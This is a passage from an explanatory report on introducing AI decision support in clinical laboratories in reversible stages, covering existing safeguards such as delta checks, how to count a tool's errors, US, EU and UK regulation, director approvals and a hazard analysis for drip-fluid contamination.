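# Introducing AI decision support in clinical laboratories in reversible steps

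## What a clinical laboratory does and where AI advice enters

A clinical laboratory tests blood, urine, tissue and other specimens and reports the results to the clinicians who ordered the tests. Its chemistry section measures substances such as sodium and glucose, haematology counts and examines blood cells, microbiology looks for infection, and anatomic pathology studies tissue under the microscope. Machines have long done most of the routine measuring. AI decision support is newer. It is software that uses a learned model, which developers fit to past data instead of writing its rules by hand, to inform a laboratory or clinical decision that a person can still change. Laboratories are starting to use such tools to flag suspect results, read images and advise on whether a report should go out, and a careful laboratory introduces them in steps it can reverse.

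### One specimen, from order to report

For example, a doctor might order a basic metabolic panel for a hospital patient on an intravenous drip. The panel is a set of routine blood chemistry tests that includes sodium, potassium, chloride and creatinine. The order goes into the laboratory information system, the software that records orders, specimens, results and reports. A nurse or phlebotomist checks the patient's identity, fills a tube and labels it. In the laboratory, staff log the tube in, spin it to separate the cells from the fluid, and look for clots, short volume or the wrong tube type. These steps make up the preanalytical phase. MLO's *Precision partners*, an article in a laboratory trade magazine, attributes up to 70% of laboratory errors to this phase.

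In the analytical phase, an analyser measures each substance. A medical laboratory technologist runs the machine, tests it and deals with its alarms. The postanalytical phase begins once the analyser has produced results, and a person or a set of rules checks whether they are believable. A technologist who doubts a result can repeat the test, phone the ward, ask for a fresh specimen or pass the case to a pathologist or clinical biochemist, who is qualified to interpret it. In tissue work, the pathologist's reading of the slide is itself the result. The laboratory director is responsible for the methods, limits and procedures. The ordering clinician, who has usually not seen the specimen, then reads the report and treats the patient.

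AI advice can enter at any of these points. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews work on clinical chemistry published between 2023 and August 2026. It describes tools that recommend tests, detect mixed-up or contaminated specimens, monitor patient results for signs of analyser faults, verify results before release and explain them afterwards. The entry point matters because a mistaken warning about a tube leads to a second check or a repeat blood draw, while a result released by mistake can reach the patient. Legal duties also vary, because they depend on what the tool is for.

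### The safeguards already in place

Any new tool enters a laboratory that already has checks against error. The oldest is the control specimen, a material with known concentrations that technologists run through the analyser at set intervals. They plot the readings on a Levey–Jennings chart, which shows the expected mean and spread, and apply the Westgard rules, which define the patterns that count as a failure, such as one reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a laboratory where patient results go automatically to manual review if staff cannot correct a control problem. Controls test only the analyser, so they cannot detect a problem with a patient's specimen, such as blood diluted by drip fluid.

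The delta check looks at the patient instead. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 as a way to find misidentified specimens, as *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* recounts. The software compares the new result with the same patient's previous one and holds it if the difference exceeds a limit. Many laboratories set that limit at the reference change value, the smallest change that measurement error and ordinary biological fluctuation would rarely produce between them:

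RCV = z × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the variation of the measurement and CVi is the variation within one healthy person, both in per cent. z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence, and the √2 is there because two measurements are involved. The choice of limit directly affects the workload. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, a study of a diabetes test, the reference change value was 8.5%, and 1.2% of results failed the check. With a fixed limit of 0.5 percentage points, 4.6% failed.

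*Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of national recommendations from a Croatian society, notes that a failed delta check may mean either that the patient has changed or that something is wrong with the specimen. The same society's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* therefore reserve the check for tests that doctors order often and whose values vary much less within one person than between people. According to these recommendations, the preanalytical errors that delta checks still catch most often are misidentification and dilution by intravenous fluid. Laboratories cannot use the check for a patient with no earlier result.

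Laboratories combine such checks in rule-based autoverification, the release of a result by software without a person reviewing it, when set conditions are met. Zhongshan Hospital's original system, described in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, had 359 rules for 60 tests:

- 120 on the range the instrument can measure
- 107 on instrument alarms
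- 60 on limits for the result
- 60 delta checks
- 8 on critical values, results that need urgent medical attention
- 4 on logic between tests, covering related measurements such as total and direct bilirubin, where the part cannot exceed the whole

A report that broke any of the rules did not go out automatically. In the system described in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the specialist who receives a held result is also shown the rule it broke. The four versions in the HbA1c study released between 79% and 84% of results without human review.

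Anyone can read rules like these, and deleting a new rule restores exactly what the system did before. But according to the MLO article, they take a long time to set up and differ from laboratory to laboratory. Most of them also examine only one test at a time.

### What a learned model adds

If a little saline from the patient's drip gets into the sample tube, it raises chloride and lowers potassium and calcium, because saline contains a lot of sodium and chloride but no potassium or calcium. Each result may stay within its own limits even though illness seldom produces that combination. Writing rules for every such combination is impractical, but a model can learn the usual relationships from past panels. Spies and colleagues, whose work Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review, trained a model on a very large set of basic metabolic panels in which contaminated samples had not been labelled, and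 it detected cases that routine practice had missed. In an earlier test, in 2023, the same group found that trained healthcare professionals did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, on simulated contamination cases. That result is poor evidence about current language models, but it is a reason to test any model on the exact task it will perform.

In microscopy, the input is an image. Software from Scopio Labs uses a digital image of a whole blood smear to sort the white cells, describe the shape of the red cells and estimate the platelets. *Precision partners* reports a 60% cut in turnaround time for sample review, which measures speed rather than accuracy.

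For tissue, *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a pilot study by Försch and colleagues on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Pathologists detected about 83% of metastases alone and 91% with the algorithm's help. This kind of figure is more useful because it measures the person and the tool together, as a laboratory would use them.

The model has more reach, but nobody can read it as they would read a list of 359 rules, and it may have picked up peculiarities of the institution where it was trained. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), a policy report by the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, warns that models from one institution may perform differently in another because patients, workflows and laboratory methods differ.

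### How to count a tool's mistakes

Imagine a laboratory that runs 1,000 blood chemistry panels a day, of which 5 are contaminated by intravenous fluid. The prevalence of contamination, the share of specimens that really have the fault, is 0.5%. The laboratory tries a tool with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the contaminated panels, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it leaves 99% of the sound panels alone. On an average day:

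| | Contaminated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 9.95 | 14.45 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 985.05 | 985.55 |

The half panel in the bottom row is a false release, a faulty result that the tool lets through, and it happens about once every two days. The ten or so flagged but sound panels are false holds: good results that wait for a review they did not need. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 4.5 out of 14.45, or 31%. In general:

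PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

About two in three warnings from this "90% and 99%" tool will therefore be wrong, because contamination is rare. If the developers had tested the same tool on 1,000 panels, half of them contaminated, it would have raised 450 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, a positive predictive value of 99%. Small changes in specificity also have a large effect. If it falls from 99% to 98%, the laboratory's false holds double to about 20 a day and the predictive value drops to 18%.

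Overall accuracy, which papers often report first, is close to useless here because a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5% of panels, more than this tool's 98.96%.

Graham and colleagues built a model to detect "wrong blood in tube" errors, where the blood in a tube belongs to a different patient from the one on the label. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that, at a simulated low prevalence, the model's positive predictive value for one common type of blood count ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on the threshold, which is the score above which the model raises a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false holds but increases false releases, and mathematics can't settle how many false holds are worth accepting to prevent one false release.

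### The stages, and what it takes to go back

A laboratory can introduce an AI tool in stages to measure how well it performs locally before patients depend on it. In local validation, staff test the tool on the laboratory's own specimens before it affects any report. In the silent run, the tool processes live specimens, but the people making decisions do not see its output. In the pilot, staff use the output in real decisions for the first time, within limits such as one site, one shift or one specimen type. For wider use, the laboratory relaxes those limits a few at a time. Monitoring starts with the pilot and continues indefinitely, because a new analyser or a different mix of patients can change how the tool performs. Before each move to a new stage, the laboratory sets an advance criterion (the result it must reach to go on) and a stop criterion (the result or event that suspends the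 tool or sends it back a stage).

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad propose nearly the same sequence, with silent testing between validation and clinical deployment, but they treat deployment as a single stage. Splitting deployment into stages is worth the effort because an error during a pilot on one shift leaves far fewer reports to correct.

To reverse a step in introducing an AI tool, a laboratory must have an earlier version of the tool, or the old rules and the manual procedure, in working order. It must also be able to find every result it reported while the tool may have been faulty, recheck those results and send corrections. Its staff must still be able to do the work without the tool.

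Software is usually the easiest of these to restore. Reports are harder, and the risk framework in the October 2026 review reflects this by treating an error as lower risk if staff can correct it before it affects care, and higher risk if it is hard to undo after someone has acted on it. Correcting a potassium value, for example, does not undo the treatment that a doctor gave because of it. Managers may overlook staffing. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025) reports more than 24,000 laboratory openings a year in the US and about 8,800 graduates. A laboratory that uses a tool to cover its vacancies may have nobody to take over the work if it withdraws the tool.

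### How far adoption has gone

The available surveys suggest that AI has not spread very far in clinical laboratories, though their estimates differ. MLO's *Data analytics in the medical laboratory* (2026) found the lowest recent rate of use. Of the 127 laboratory professionals surveyed, 7% reported active use of AI, 11% reported a pilot, and 61% reported no near-term plans. In ASCP's 2024 survey of US laboratories, 17.4% of respondents used AI. European figures are higher. In *A comprehensive survey of artificial intelligence adoption in European laboratory medicine*, Cadamuro, Carobene and colleagues (2025) found ongoing AI projects in 25.6% of laboratories in October 2023, based on 195 usable responses. *Artificial intelligence in clinical microbiology* (2025) found that 25.4% of 163 Italian microbiology professionals reported current use in the winter of 2024–25, but only 13.6% said they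 understood the concepts well.

These numbers measure different things. A "project" may be research that never affects a report, and the AI use that ASCP found was mostly in information systems, quality work and anatomic pathology. People interested in AI are probably also more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The share of laboratories where a learned model influences live results is therefore probably smaller than the European figures suggest. *Awareness, attitudes, and perceived barriers to artificial intelligence adoption* (Palaoğlu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 170 staff of Turkish biochemistry laboratories in mid-2025 and found minimal routine use. More than half had never been trained in AI, and 70% named the lack of standard operating procedures as a barrier.

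AI adoption is somewhat further along in tissue pathology. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* reports that several assistive systems have entered regulated clinical workflows, that the evidence is strongest in prostate and breast pathology, and that uptake elsewhere is uneven.

AI tools for clinical laboratories have been studied much more than they have been used. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found mostly retrospective studies, in which researchers run a model on stored data, and few that followed a tool through routine operation. Researchers cannot learn from stored data how staff react to a warning. Stored data also contain the laboratory's past mistakes. If staff missed a contaminated panel years ago, it may be labelled as sound, and a model that flags it may be marked wrong. Staged tests include only the errors that researchers choose. Şişman and colleagues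 reported 99.98% accuracy for a robot that sorts blood tubes and checks them for errors, but they had planted the errors themselves, in 1,000 tubes and seven prepared scenarios.

One exception is a verification system that Zhu and colleagues built for a biochemistry laboratory. In double-blind operational testing, it passed 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. This gain is worthwhile, but it comes from one study. According to the review, there is little evidence of benefits that last after routine deployment, and unsuccessful evaluations may go unpublished. Neale, Wong and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole of laboratory medicine and concluded that AI has made little meaningful progress in clinical use beyond rule-based autoverification, partly because modelling methods were not robust enough for the complexity of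 laboratory data.

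## Which rules apply and who must approve each step

Two sets of rules apply to AI decision support in an American laboratory. The first governs the laboratory and its staff, whatever tools they use. The second governs the software as a product and falls mainly on the company that sells it, so a laboratory that buys a tool can leave much of the work of meeting these rules to the seller. A laboratory that builds its own tool has to do more itself, and the law is unsettled on some of what it must do.

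### CLIA and the evidence needed before the first result

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) are the federal law on testing human specimens for patient care. A laboratory needs a CLIA certificate to report patient results, and the regulations set standards for its staff, procedures and quality control. According to HHS, the federal health department, three of its agencies administer CLIA. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) write the rules, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts tests by complexity, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conduct research and develop technical standards.

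Section 493.1253 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (online in the government's eCFR) matters most for a new tool. It distinguishes verifying a test system's performance from establishing it.

A laboratory that introduces an unmodified test system cleared or approved by the FDA must verify the system's performance before reporting any patient result. Staff must show that they can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range (the span of values the system can reliably report). They must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit the laboratory's patients.

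A laboratory must establish performance when it modifies a cleared system, builds its own, or uses one that comes without performance specifications. Because staff can't rely on a manufacturer's figures in these cases, they must determine accuracy, precision, reportable range, normal values, analytical sensitivity, analytical specificity and anything else the test needs. Analytical sensitivity usually means the smallest amount a method can detect, and analytical specificity means how well it avoids interference from other substances. These differ from a tool's sensitivity and specificity for contaminated panels. The regulation sets no sample size for verifying or establishing performance.

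Even a small change can require the laboratory to establish a tool's performance itself, rather than only verify the company's figures. Suppose a cleared tool flags a panel when its score passes 0.8, and the laboratory lowers the threshold to 0.6 to catch more contamination, against the instructions. The laboratory is now using a modified system, and the company's sensitivity and specificity figures no longer apply. CLIA also treats a modified test as high complexity, which means stricter staff qualifications. Choosing a threshold within a range the instructions allow is not a modification.

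These requirements fit some learned models badly. The regulations define a test system as the instructions, instruments, equipment, reagents and supplies that staff need to perform a test and generate a result. Software that sorts white cells from a smear image produces part of the result, so it easily fits this definition. A tool that warns of drip fluid in a tube produces no patient result and has no normal values, so it is unclear whether the definition covers it. The cautious course is to treat it as part of the test system, because CLIA's quality rules cover the whole testing process and an inspector who traces a wrong potassium value back to the tool will want evidence that it worked.

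The same section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Standard* (2025), also requires the laboratory to base its control procedures on the performance it found and to document all of this work. The laboratory must keep the performance records for as long as it uses the system, and for at least two years.

### What the laboratory director must approve

eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* makes the director of a high-complexity laboratory legally responsible for the laboratory's overall operation, the competence of its staff and the accuracy of its reports.

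Directors can delegate much of the work. *Delegation of Laboratory Director Responsibilities* (2022), a chart from the laboratory accreditor ACHC, lists choosing methods and verifying their accuracy among the duties that a director may give to a qualified colleague. Under CMS's interpretive guidelines for inspectors, a director may also delegate making the procedure manual available to staff, but must personally sign new and revised procedures.

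The laboratory director therefore formally approves the use of an AI tool by signing its written procedure. A technical supervisor may run the local validation and write it up, but the tool should not affect a report until the director has signed a procedure that describes which specimens the tool covers, who sees the warning, what that person does next and how work continues if the software fails. When the laboratory extends the tool from one shift to all shifts, the procedure changes and the director signs again. This suits a staged introduction because each stage can have its own version of the procedure, and the laboratory can roll back by returning to the previous signed version.

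The value of an approval depends on how well the signer understands the tool. A director who could judge a new potassium method alone may need help from a statistician or informatics specialist to judge an AI tool, and it is worth recording who helped.

### When the FDA treats the software as a device

Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, a software function must meet four conditions:

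- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests specimens taken from the body), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
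- It lets that professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition excludes most software that analyses images. Software that reads a digital slide to help diagnose cancer is analysing a medical image, so it cannot use this exemption even if a pathologist makes the final diagnosis. Software that turns an analyser's light or voltage readings into a test result cannot use it either.

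A tool that receives finished sodium and potassium values has a better case for exemption, since a reported value is medical information rather than a raw signal. It may still fail the fourth condition if the technologist sees only a score. Showing the values behind the warning beside the patient's previous panel would help. The third condition is also hard to apply, because a warning about a tube is not obviously a recommendation about treatment. A separate exemption covers software that stores, transfers or displays laboratory results, but not functions intended to interpret or analyse them.

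The FDA revised its decision-support guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The limit on images and diagnostic signals remains because it is in the statute, which guidance cannot change.

One recent example is Artera's breast cancer tool. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on diagnostics policy, gives its device classification as 21 CFR 864.3755, the regulation for pathology software that analyses digital images for breast cancer prognosis. The FDA's review includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. Such clearance applies to a stated use, so a buyer has to compare that use with its own specimens, scanners and patients.

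The law on tools that laboratories build themselves changed in 2025. A May 2024 FDA rule would have regulated laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself, as devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the FDA restored the earlier wording in September. In its September letter to CMS (AMP (2026)), the Association for Molecular Pathology interprets the decision as confirming that such tests are not devices and that CLIA alone governs them at federal level.

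AMP was a plaintiff. The ruling may not cover a laboratory's own AI model, because the court ruled on testing services, and a program that reads slides or warns about tubes across fifty different tests could count as separate software. A laboratory that sells its model or passes it to another hospital looks even more like a manufacturer. Before validation starts, a laboratory with its own model should get a short written opinion from regulatory counsel on whether the tool is a device, and keep it.

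Federal certification rules have required developers of health records software to disclose "source attributes" for predictive tools, such as how they trained and tested them, and to manage the tools' risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that a final rule of 28 October 2026 removes both requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December, though most of its removals of certification criteria apply from 1 January 2027. To keep getting this information, a laboratory whose tool comes inside the hospital's records system should write the disclosures into the contract.

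### What the College of American Pathologists checks

Many laboratories show that they meet CLIA through a private accreditor that CMS has approved, such as the College of American Pathologists (CAP). CAP's inspectors use checklists that it updates every year. Its announcement of the 2025 edition lists digital pathology and remote data review among the main changes (CAP, 2025).

The relevant section of the laboratory general checklist is now titled "Digital Pathology Including Remote Data Assessment". Newitt (2026), in CAP's magazine, quotes a member of the checklists committee who gave developments in algorithms and AI as one reason for the revision. But the changes Newitt describes mostly concern people who review images or data away from the laboratory. A patient's report must identify the remote site by address or code. A remote site with its own CLIA certificate counts as a separate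 laboratory to which the first has referred the work.

The 2025 checklists listed by CAP (2025) include no separate one for AI, so a laboratory has to build its case for compliance from the parts on method validation, computer services, digital image analysis and the director's duties. The 2025 edition appeared in December, so a laboratory planning to go live around the turn of the year should ask CAP for the 2026 edition and the AI guide planned for 2026.

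### The dispute over naming AI in CLIA

The main CLIA regulations date from 1992. On 16 July 2026, CMS and the CDC asked the public how to update them, with comments due by 14 September. The agencies asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results, how they verify the software, and how they manage automation and cloud analytics. This request for information changes no existing requirement, though the agencies may use the replies to write new rules or guidance (National Law Review, 2026).

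They also asked about "data-only facilities", which analyse genetic data or digital images, or calculate risks, without handling a specimen. CMS says, in a passage quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026), that it has received questions about whether such facilities need a CLIA certificate, and that some of them may be makers of medical device software. The existing rules only partly answer those questions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines "distributive testing" as testing in which two or more laboratories share a specimen, or part of it, to reach a final result, but a company that receives only an image file shares no specimen.

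A federal advisory workgroup had already considered this in 2022. According to National Law Review, the workgroup agreed that images and data may count as material derived from the human body, and it supported CLIA oversight of sites that interpret them for patient care. Members thought a static model could fit the current rules if laboratories validated it and revalidated it after significant changes, while a model that keeps learning might need continuing revalidation or its own quality-control requirements. The workgroup's final report, from CDC (2024), also records doubts about CLIA's reach, including a comment that the regulations would have difficulty covering clinical interpretation and follow-up.

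In *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) calls on Congress and federal agencies to update CLIA so that it explicitly covers AI systems. ADLM also wants agreed standards for validation and mandatory monitoring after go-live, since even an unchanged model can lose accuracy. In September, ADLM (2026) told the agencies that AI tools should remain subject to the same expertise, quality systems, validation and monitoring as traditional tests.

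CAP takes the opposing position in *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026). It asks regulators to keep CLIA technology-neutral so that laboratories can adopt new tools under the existing specialty rules. It also insists that pathologists must oversee AI and that software cannot make a diagnosis or take responsibility for a care decision.

ADLM and CAP disagree less than their headlines suggest, and mostly about wording. ADLM opposes a separate, duplicative system for AI, and CAP agrees with ADLM that laboratories cannot properly validate a tool whose developer withholds essential information. CAP's worry is reasonable because the regulations seldom change, so a rule that names today's models could still be in force after laboratories have stopped using them.

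But general wording has left a gap, since the definition of a test system does not mention software. CMS could fix that without using the term AI, by adding to the definition any software that helps produce or check a result. ADLM's case is stronger on monitoring, because control specimens can all pass while a model's warnings get worse. A new technology-neutral rule could require monitoring of software too, but CAP's recommendations do not propose one.

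CLIA's performance standards concern whether a test measures accurately. In its letter, AMP also wants laboratories to be required to establish the clinical validity of tests they develop, by showing that a result corresponds to the patient's condition or risk. AMP would accept many kinds of evidence, including published literature, case-control studies, clinical trials and real-world data. For a model that predicts, say, whether a cancer will return, this requirement would matter more than whether the regulations mention artificial intelligence. It might affect a contamination tool very little, because such a tool makes a claim about the specimen.

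According to an AI-written comparison on Discoveries in Health Policy, H.R. 8890, a bill in Congress, would put laboratory-developed tests under CLIA, expressly including patient-specific digital laboratory data and software run elsewhere, and would require a review of the regulations at least every five years. The bill is not law, and a laboratory should read its text before planning around it.

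CMS has meanwhile made the boundary harder to predict. In the summer of 2026, it proposed moving payment for software analyses of existing laboratory data from the laboratory fee schedule to the hospital outpatient system, as described in Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. CMS reasoned in part that these analyses do not inherently need a CLIA-certified laboratory. AMP called the move premature while the CLIA request was open.

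Discoveries in Health Policy's *OPPS Rule* (2026), which relies on ChatGPT-written summaries of the comment letters, reports that CAP and the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA) also objected. As a compromise, ACLA suggested keeping the tests on the laboratory fee schedule but paying only if a certified and accredited laboratory did the work, which would at least align payment with oversight. CMS released the final payment rule on 4 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026). Any laboratory that bills for such analyses needs to check how the rule treats their codes.

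On 13 November CMS followed with a roadmap for clinical AI, which the administration calls "clinical super intelligence". National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes it as non-binding, with phased implementation that gives priority to low-risk uses. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) adds that CMS plans to support staged adoption through performance reporting, patient consent and continuous monitoring. The roadmap favours introducing tools in steps, but it doesn't change the CLIA regulations or what a director has to sign.

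### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, (EU) 2017/746, covers software that its manufacturer intends to provide diagnostic information from specimens. It sorts devices into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess devices in classes B to D before the manufacturer can sell them with a CE mark. Older devices may stay on sale under transitional terms that expire between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, depending on class. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate, the class and the intended purpose.

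Hospitals can make and use their own devices without a CE mark under Article 5(5). The main conditions are:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system, and its laboratory complies with the standard EN ISO 15189 or applicable national provisions.
- It publishes a declaration about the device and gives the authorities information on request.
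- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.
- From 31 December 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

A laboratory can easily break the ban on transfer with software, because sending a copy takes seconds. A university hospital that lends its model to a neighbouring hospital with a different legal owner loses the exemption. The last condition carries a longer-term risk, because a laboratory may build a good contamination tool in 2027 and have to justify keeping it four years later if a company then sells something similar.

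The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI diagnostic devices that need a notified body's assessment. Users must monitor these systems, keep their logs and assign trained people to oversee them. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as diagnostic devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's separate high-risk list. In-house tools under Article 5(5) need no notified body, so on the wording of the Act they appear to fall outside the high-risk category for products.

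ISO 15189:2022 is the international standard for quality and competence in medical laboratories. Its clause on automated selection, review and release of results suits learned models well, although the standard has no chapter on them. The laboratory must specify and approve the criteria, validate them before use and verify them again after system changes that could affect them. Staff must be able to identify results the system has held for manual review, and the laboratory must have a way to suspend the automation quickly. None of the American rules described above requires an off switch so directly. A US laboratory could copy this clause into its own procedure at almost no cost.

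Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs a pilot scheme called the AI Airlock, where it works with developers to test ways of producing evidence for AI medical devices. One project in the first phase was about monitoring AI tools after hospitals had installed them, and the second phase included cancer diagnostics. Taking part is not approval, so a laboratory offered an Airlock product still needs to check for a UKCA or CE marking.

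### Approvals and records at each stage

CLIA requires a laboratory to have performance evidence before it reports patient results with a new test system, and requires the director to sign each new or changed procedure. CLIA has no separate rules for silent runs or pilots, so the table's entries for those stages are recommended practice. The EU items apply only in the EU.

| Stage | Approval | Record for a purchased tool | Record for an in-house tool |
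|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Director, with the head of the service that will use the output | Intended use; FDA clearance or CE certificate, or the seller's written reasons why the tool is not a device; contract terms on access to performance data | Written opinion on device status; in the EU, the Article 5(5) file |
| Local validation | Director or qualified delegate approves the plan and the results | Verification against the manufacturer's figures; full establishment of performance if the laboratory has modified the tool | Full establishment of performance; training data, thresholds and locked version |
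| Silent run | Director | Plan showing who cannot see the output; version number; advance criterion; data agreement if results leave the hospital | The same, with the name of the person responsible for the code |
| Pilot | Director signs a procedure limited by site, shift, specimen type or user | Signed procedure; staff training; advance and stop criteria; manual fallback | The same, with named technical cover for every pilot shift |
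| Wider use | Director signs a revised procedure at each extension | Pilot results; check that the new use is within the manufacturer's instructions | Pilot results; new performance data for any new specimen type or analyser |
| Monitoring | Director or delegate reviews at set intervals | Performance figures, overrides and incidents; problems reported to the manufacturer | The same figures; in the EU, the review of clinical experience and any corrective action |
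| Update | Director approves before the new version affects reports | Manufacturer's description of the change; whether a predetermined change control plan covers it; repeat verification | Change record; new locked version; repeat tests of whatever the change could affect |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Senior person on duty may suspend; director approves any restart | Time, reason and affected results; notice to the manufacturer; corrected reports where needed | Time, reason and affected results; cause and repair; corrected reports where needed |

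## Choosing the task and writing the rollout plan

The laboratory has to decide what the tool will do before the director has a procedure to sign. Nicholas Spies, who leads applied AI at ARUP Laboratories, told CAP's magazine that laboratories should start with the problem and the reason the simplest approach won't solve it (Albert, 2025). His colleague Tracy George adds, in a summary of an ARUP white paper, that AI can't fix a bad process and that laboratories can often gain more without it.

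A laboratory should first try two simple remedies for contamination by drip fluid. One is better collection. The 2025 review *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories*, by Shean, Maucione and Spies, cites a comparison in which blood from a catheter gave much the same results as blood from a needle, provided staff paused the infusion and discarded the first few millilitres.

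The other remedy is a better set of rules. The review describes rules that Newbigging and colleagues wrote for the pattern each fluid leaves. Saline, for example, leaves high chloride, a fall in total protein and a low anion gap (sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate). In six months of live use at a large hospital laboratory, 92% of the flags were correct. These rules mostly catch severe contamination, so a learned model is worth the extra effort only if the milder cases matter.

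### What makes a good first task

A good first task is one where staff can soon find out whether the tool was right, someone can catch its errors before they harm a patient, cases are frequent enough to measure the tool's performance, and the manual procedure can continue alongside the tool.

Detecting contamination does fairly well on the first of these, because the odd values return to where they were before if a nurse takes a clean specimen a few hours later. *Practical Machine Learning in the Clinical Laboratory*, a teaching website, uses this in a worked example that pairs a live model with a retrospective one. The live model uses only the current and previous panels. The retrospective model also uses the next panel, so it can label the live model's flags as right or wrong. With a model that predicts whether a cancer will return, the laboratory would wait years for the same information.

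But many patients have no second specimen. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (Maucione, McLamb and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 38% of blood counts at one institution and 46% at another had both an earlier and a later result within 48 hours. There is also no gold-standard test for contamination, so some flags will stay unresolved.

The other three properties depend on the laboratory. Contamination is easy to catch while the panel is still in the building, and the old delta checks can keep running. A laboratory with five contaminated panels a day sees about 150 a month, plenty to measure. But in a community laboratory, Newbigging's rules flagged only about 0.003% of samples. At 1,000 samples a day, that is roughly one a month, so a pilot there would take years to show anything.

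A tool can also be accurate but not useful. In *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025), Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, describes a model that alerts doctors to bleeding in the brain. Doctors largely ignored it because many alerts were for inpatients who had just had surgery, in whom some blood is expected. ARUP chose a more useful task in flow cytometry, a method of sorting and counting cells. Its pathologists often asked for extra tubes after seeing a case, which added a day, so ARUP built a model to predict those requests. A wrong prediction either wastes a tube or leaves the case to wait the extra day it would have waited without the model.

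Once the laboratory has chosen a task, it should write down the intended use. ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* asks for the purpose, the patients, the decision the tool supports and the setting. Lennerz, Salgado and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic quality model (DQM)*, add the useful question of whether the tool changes the test itself, the procedure around the test, or the service to clinicians. For the example laboratory, the statement could read: "The tool examines basic metabolic panels before release and warns a technologist when a specimen may contain at least 10% intravenous fluid. It changes the review procedure but not any measured value."

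### A hazard analysis for the contamination flag

A hazard analysis lists the ways a tool can fail, how each failure could affect a patient, how often it is likely to happen, who would notice and what limits the harm. For a contamination flag, the main failures are releasing a result from a contaminated sample (a false release) and holding a valid result (a false hold).

The effect of a false release follows from simple mixing. If a share m of the specimen is drip fluid, then:

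reported value = (1 − m) × patient's value + m × fluid's value

Normal saline contains 154 mmol/L each of sodium and chloride, and no potassium. Suppose that saline makes up 10% of a specimen from a patient with a high potassium of 5.4 mmol/L. The analyser will report about 4.9, a normal result that is unlikely to be questioned, and sodium rises only from 140 to 141.4. If the contaminant is 5% dextrose, a sugar solution of about 5,000 mg/dL, the same 10% raises a glucose of 100 mg/dL to 590. A doctor who gives insulin for that result can cause a possibly fatal drop in blood sugar. An article published by ADLM points out that the added sugar can also hide low glucose in a newborn.

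Spies and Farnsworth (2024), in *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results*, applied this arithmetic to 928,742 real panels from one hospital. If saline had made up 10% of each sample, about 51% of calcium results and 21% of potassium results would have carried the wrong abnormal or critical flag. The study did not measure how doctors responded.

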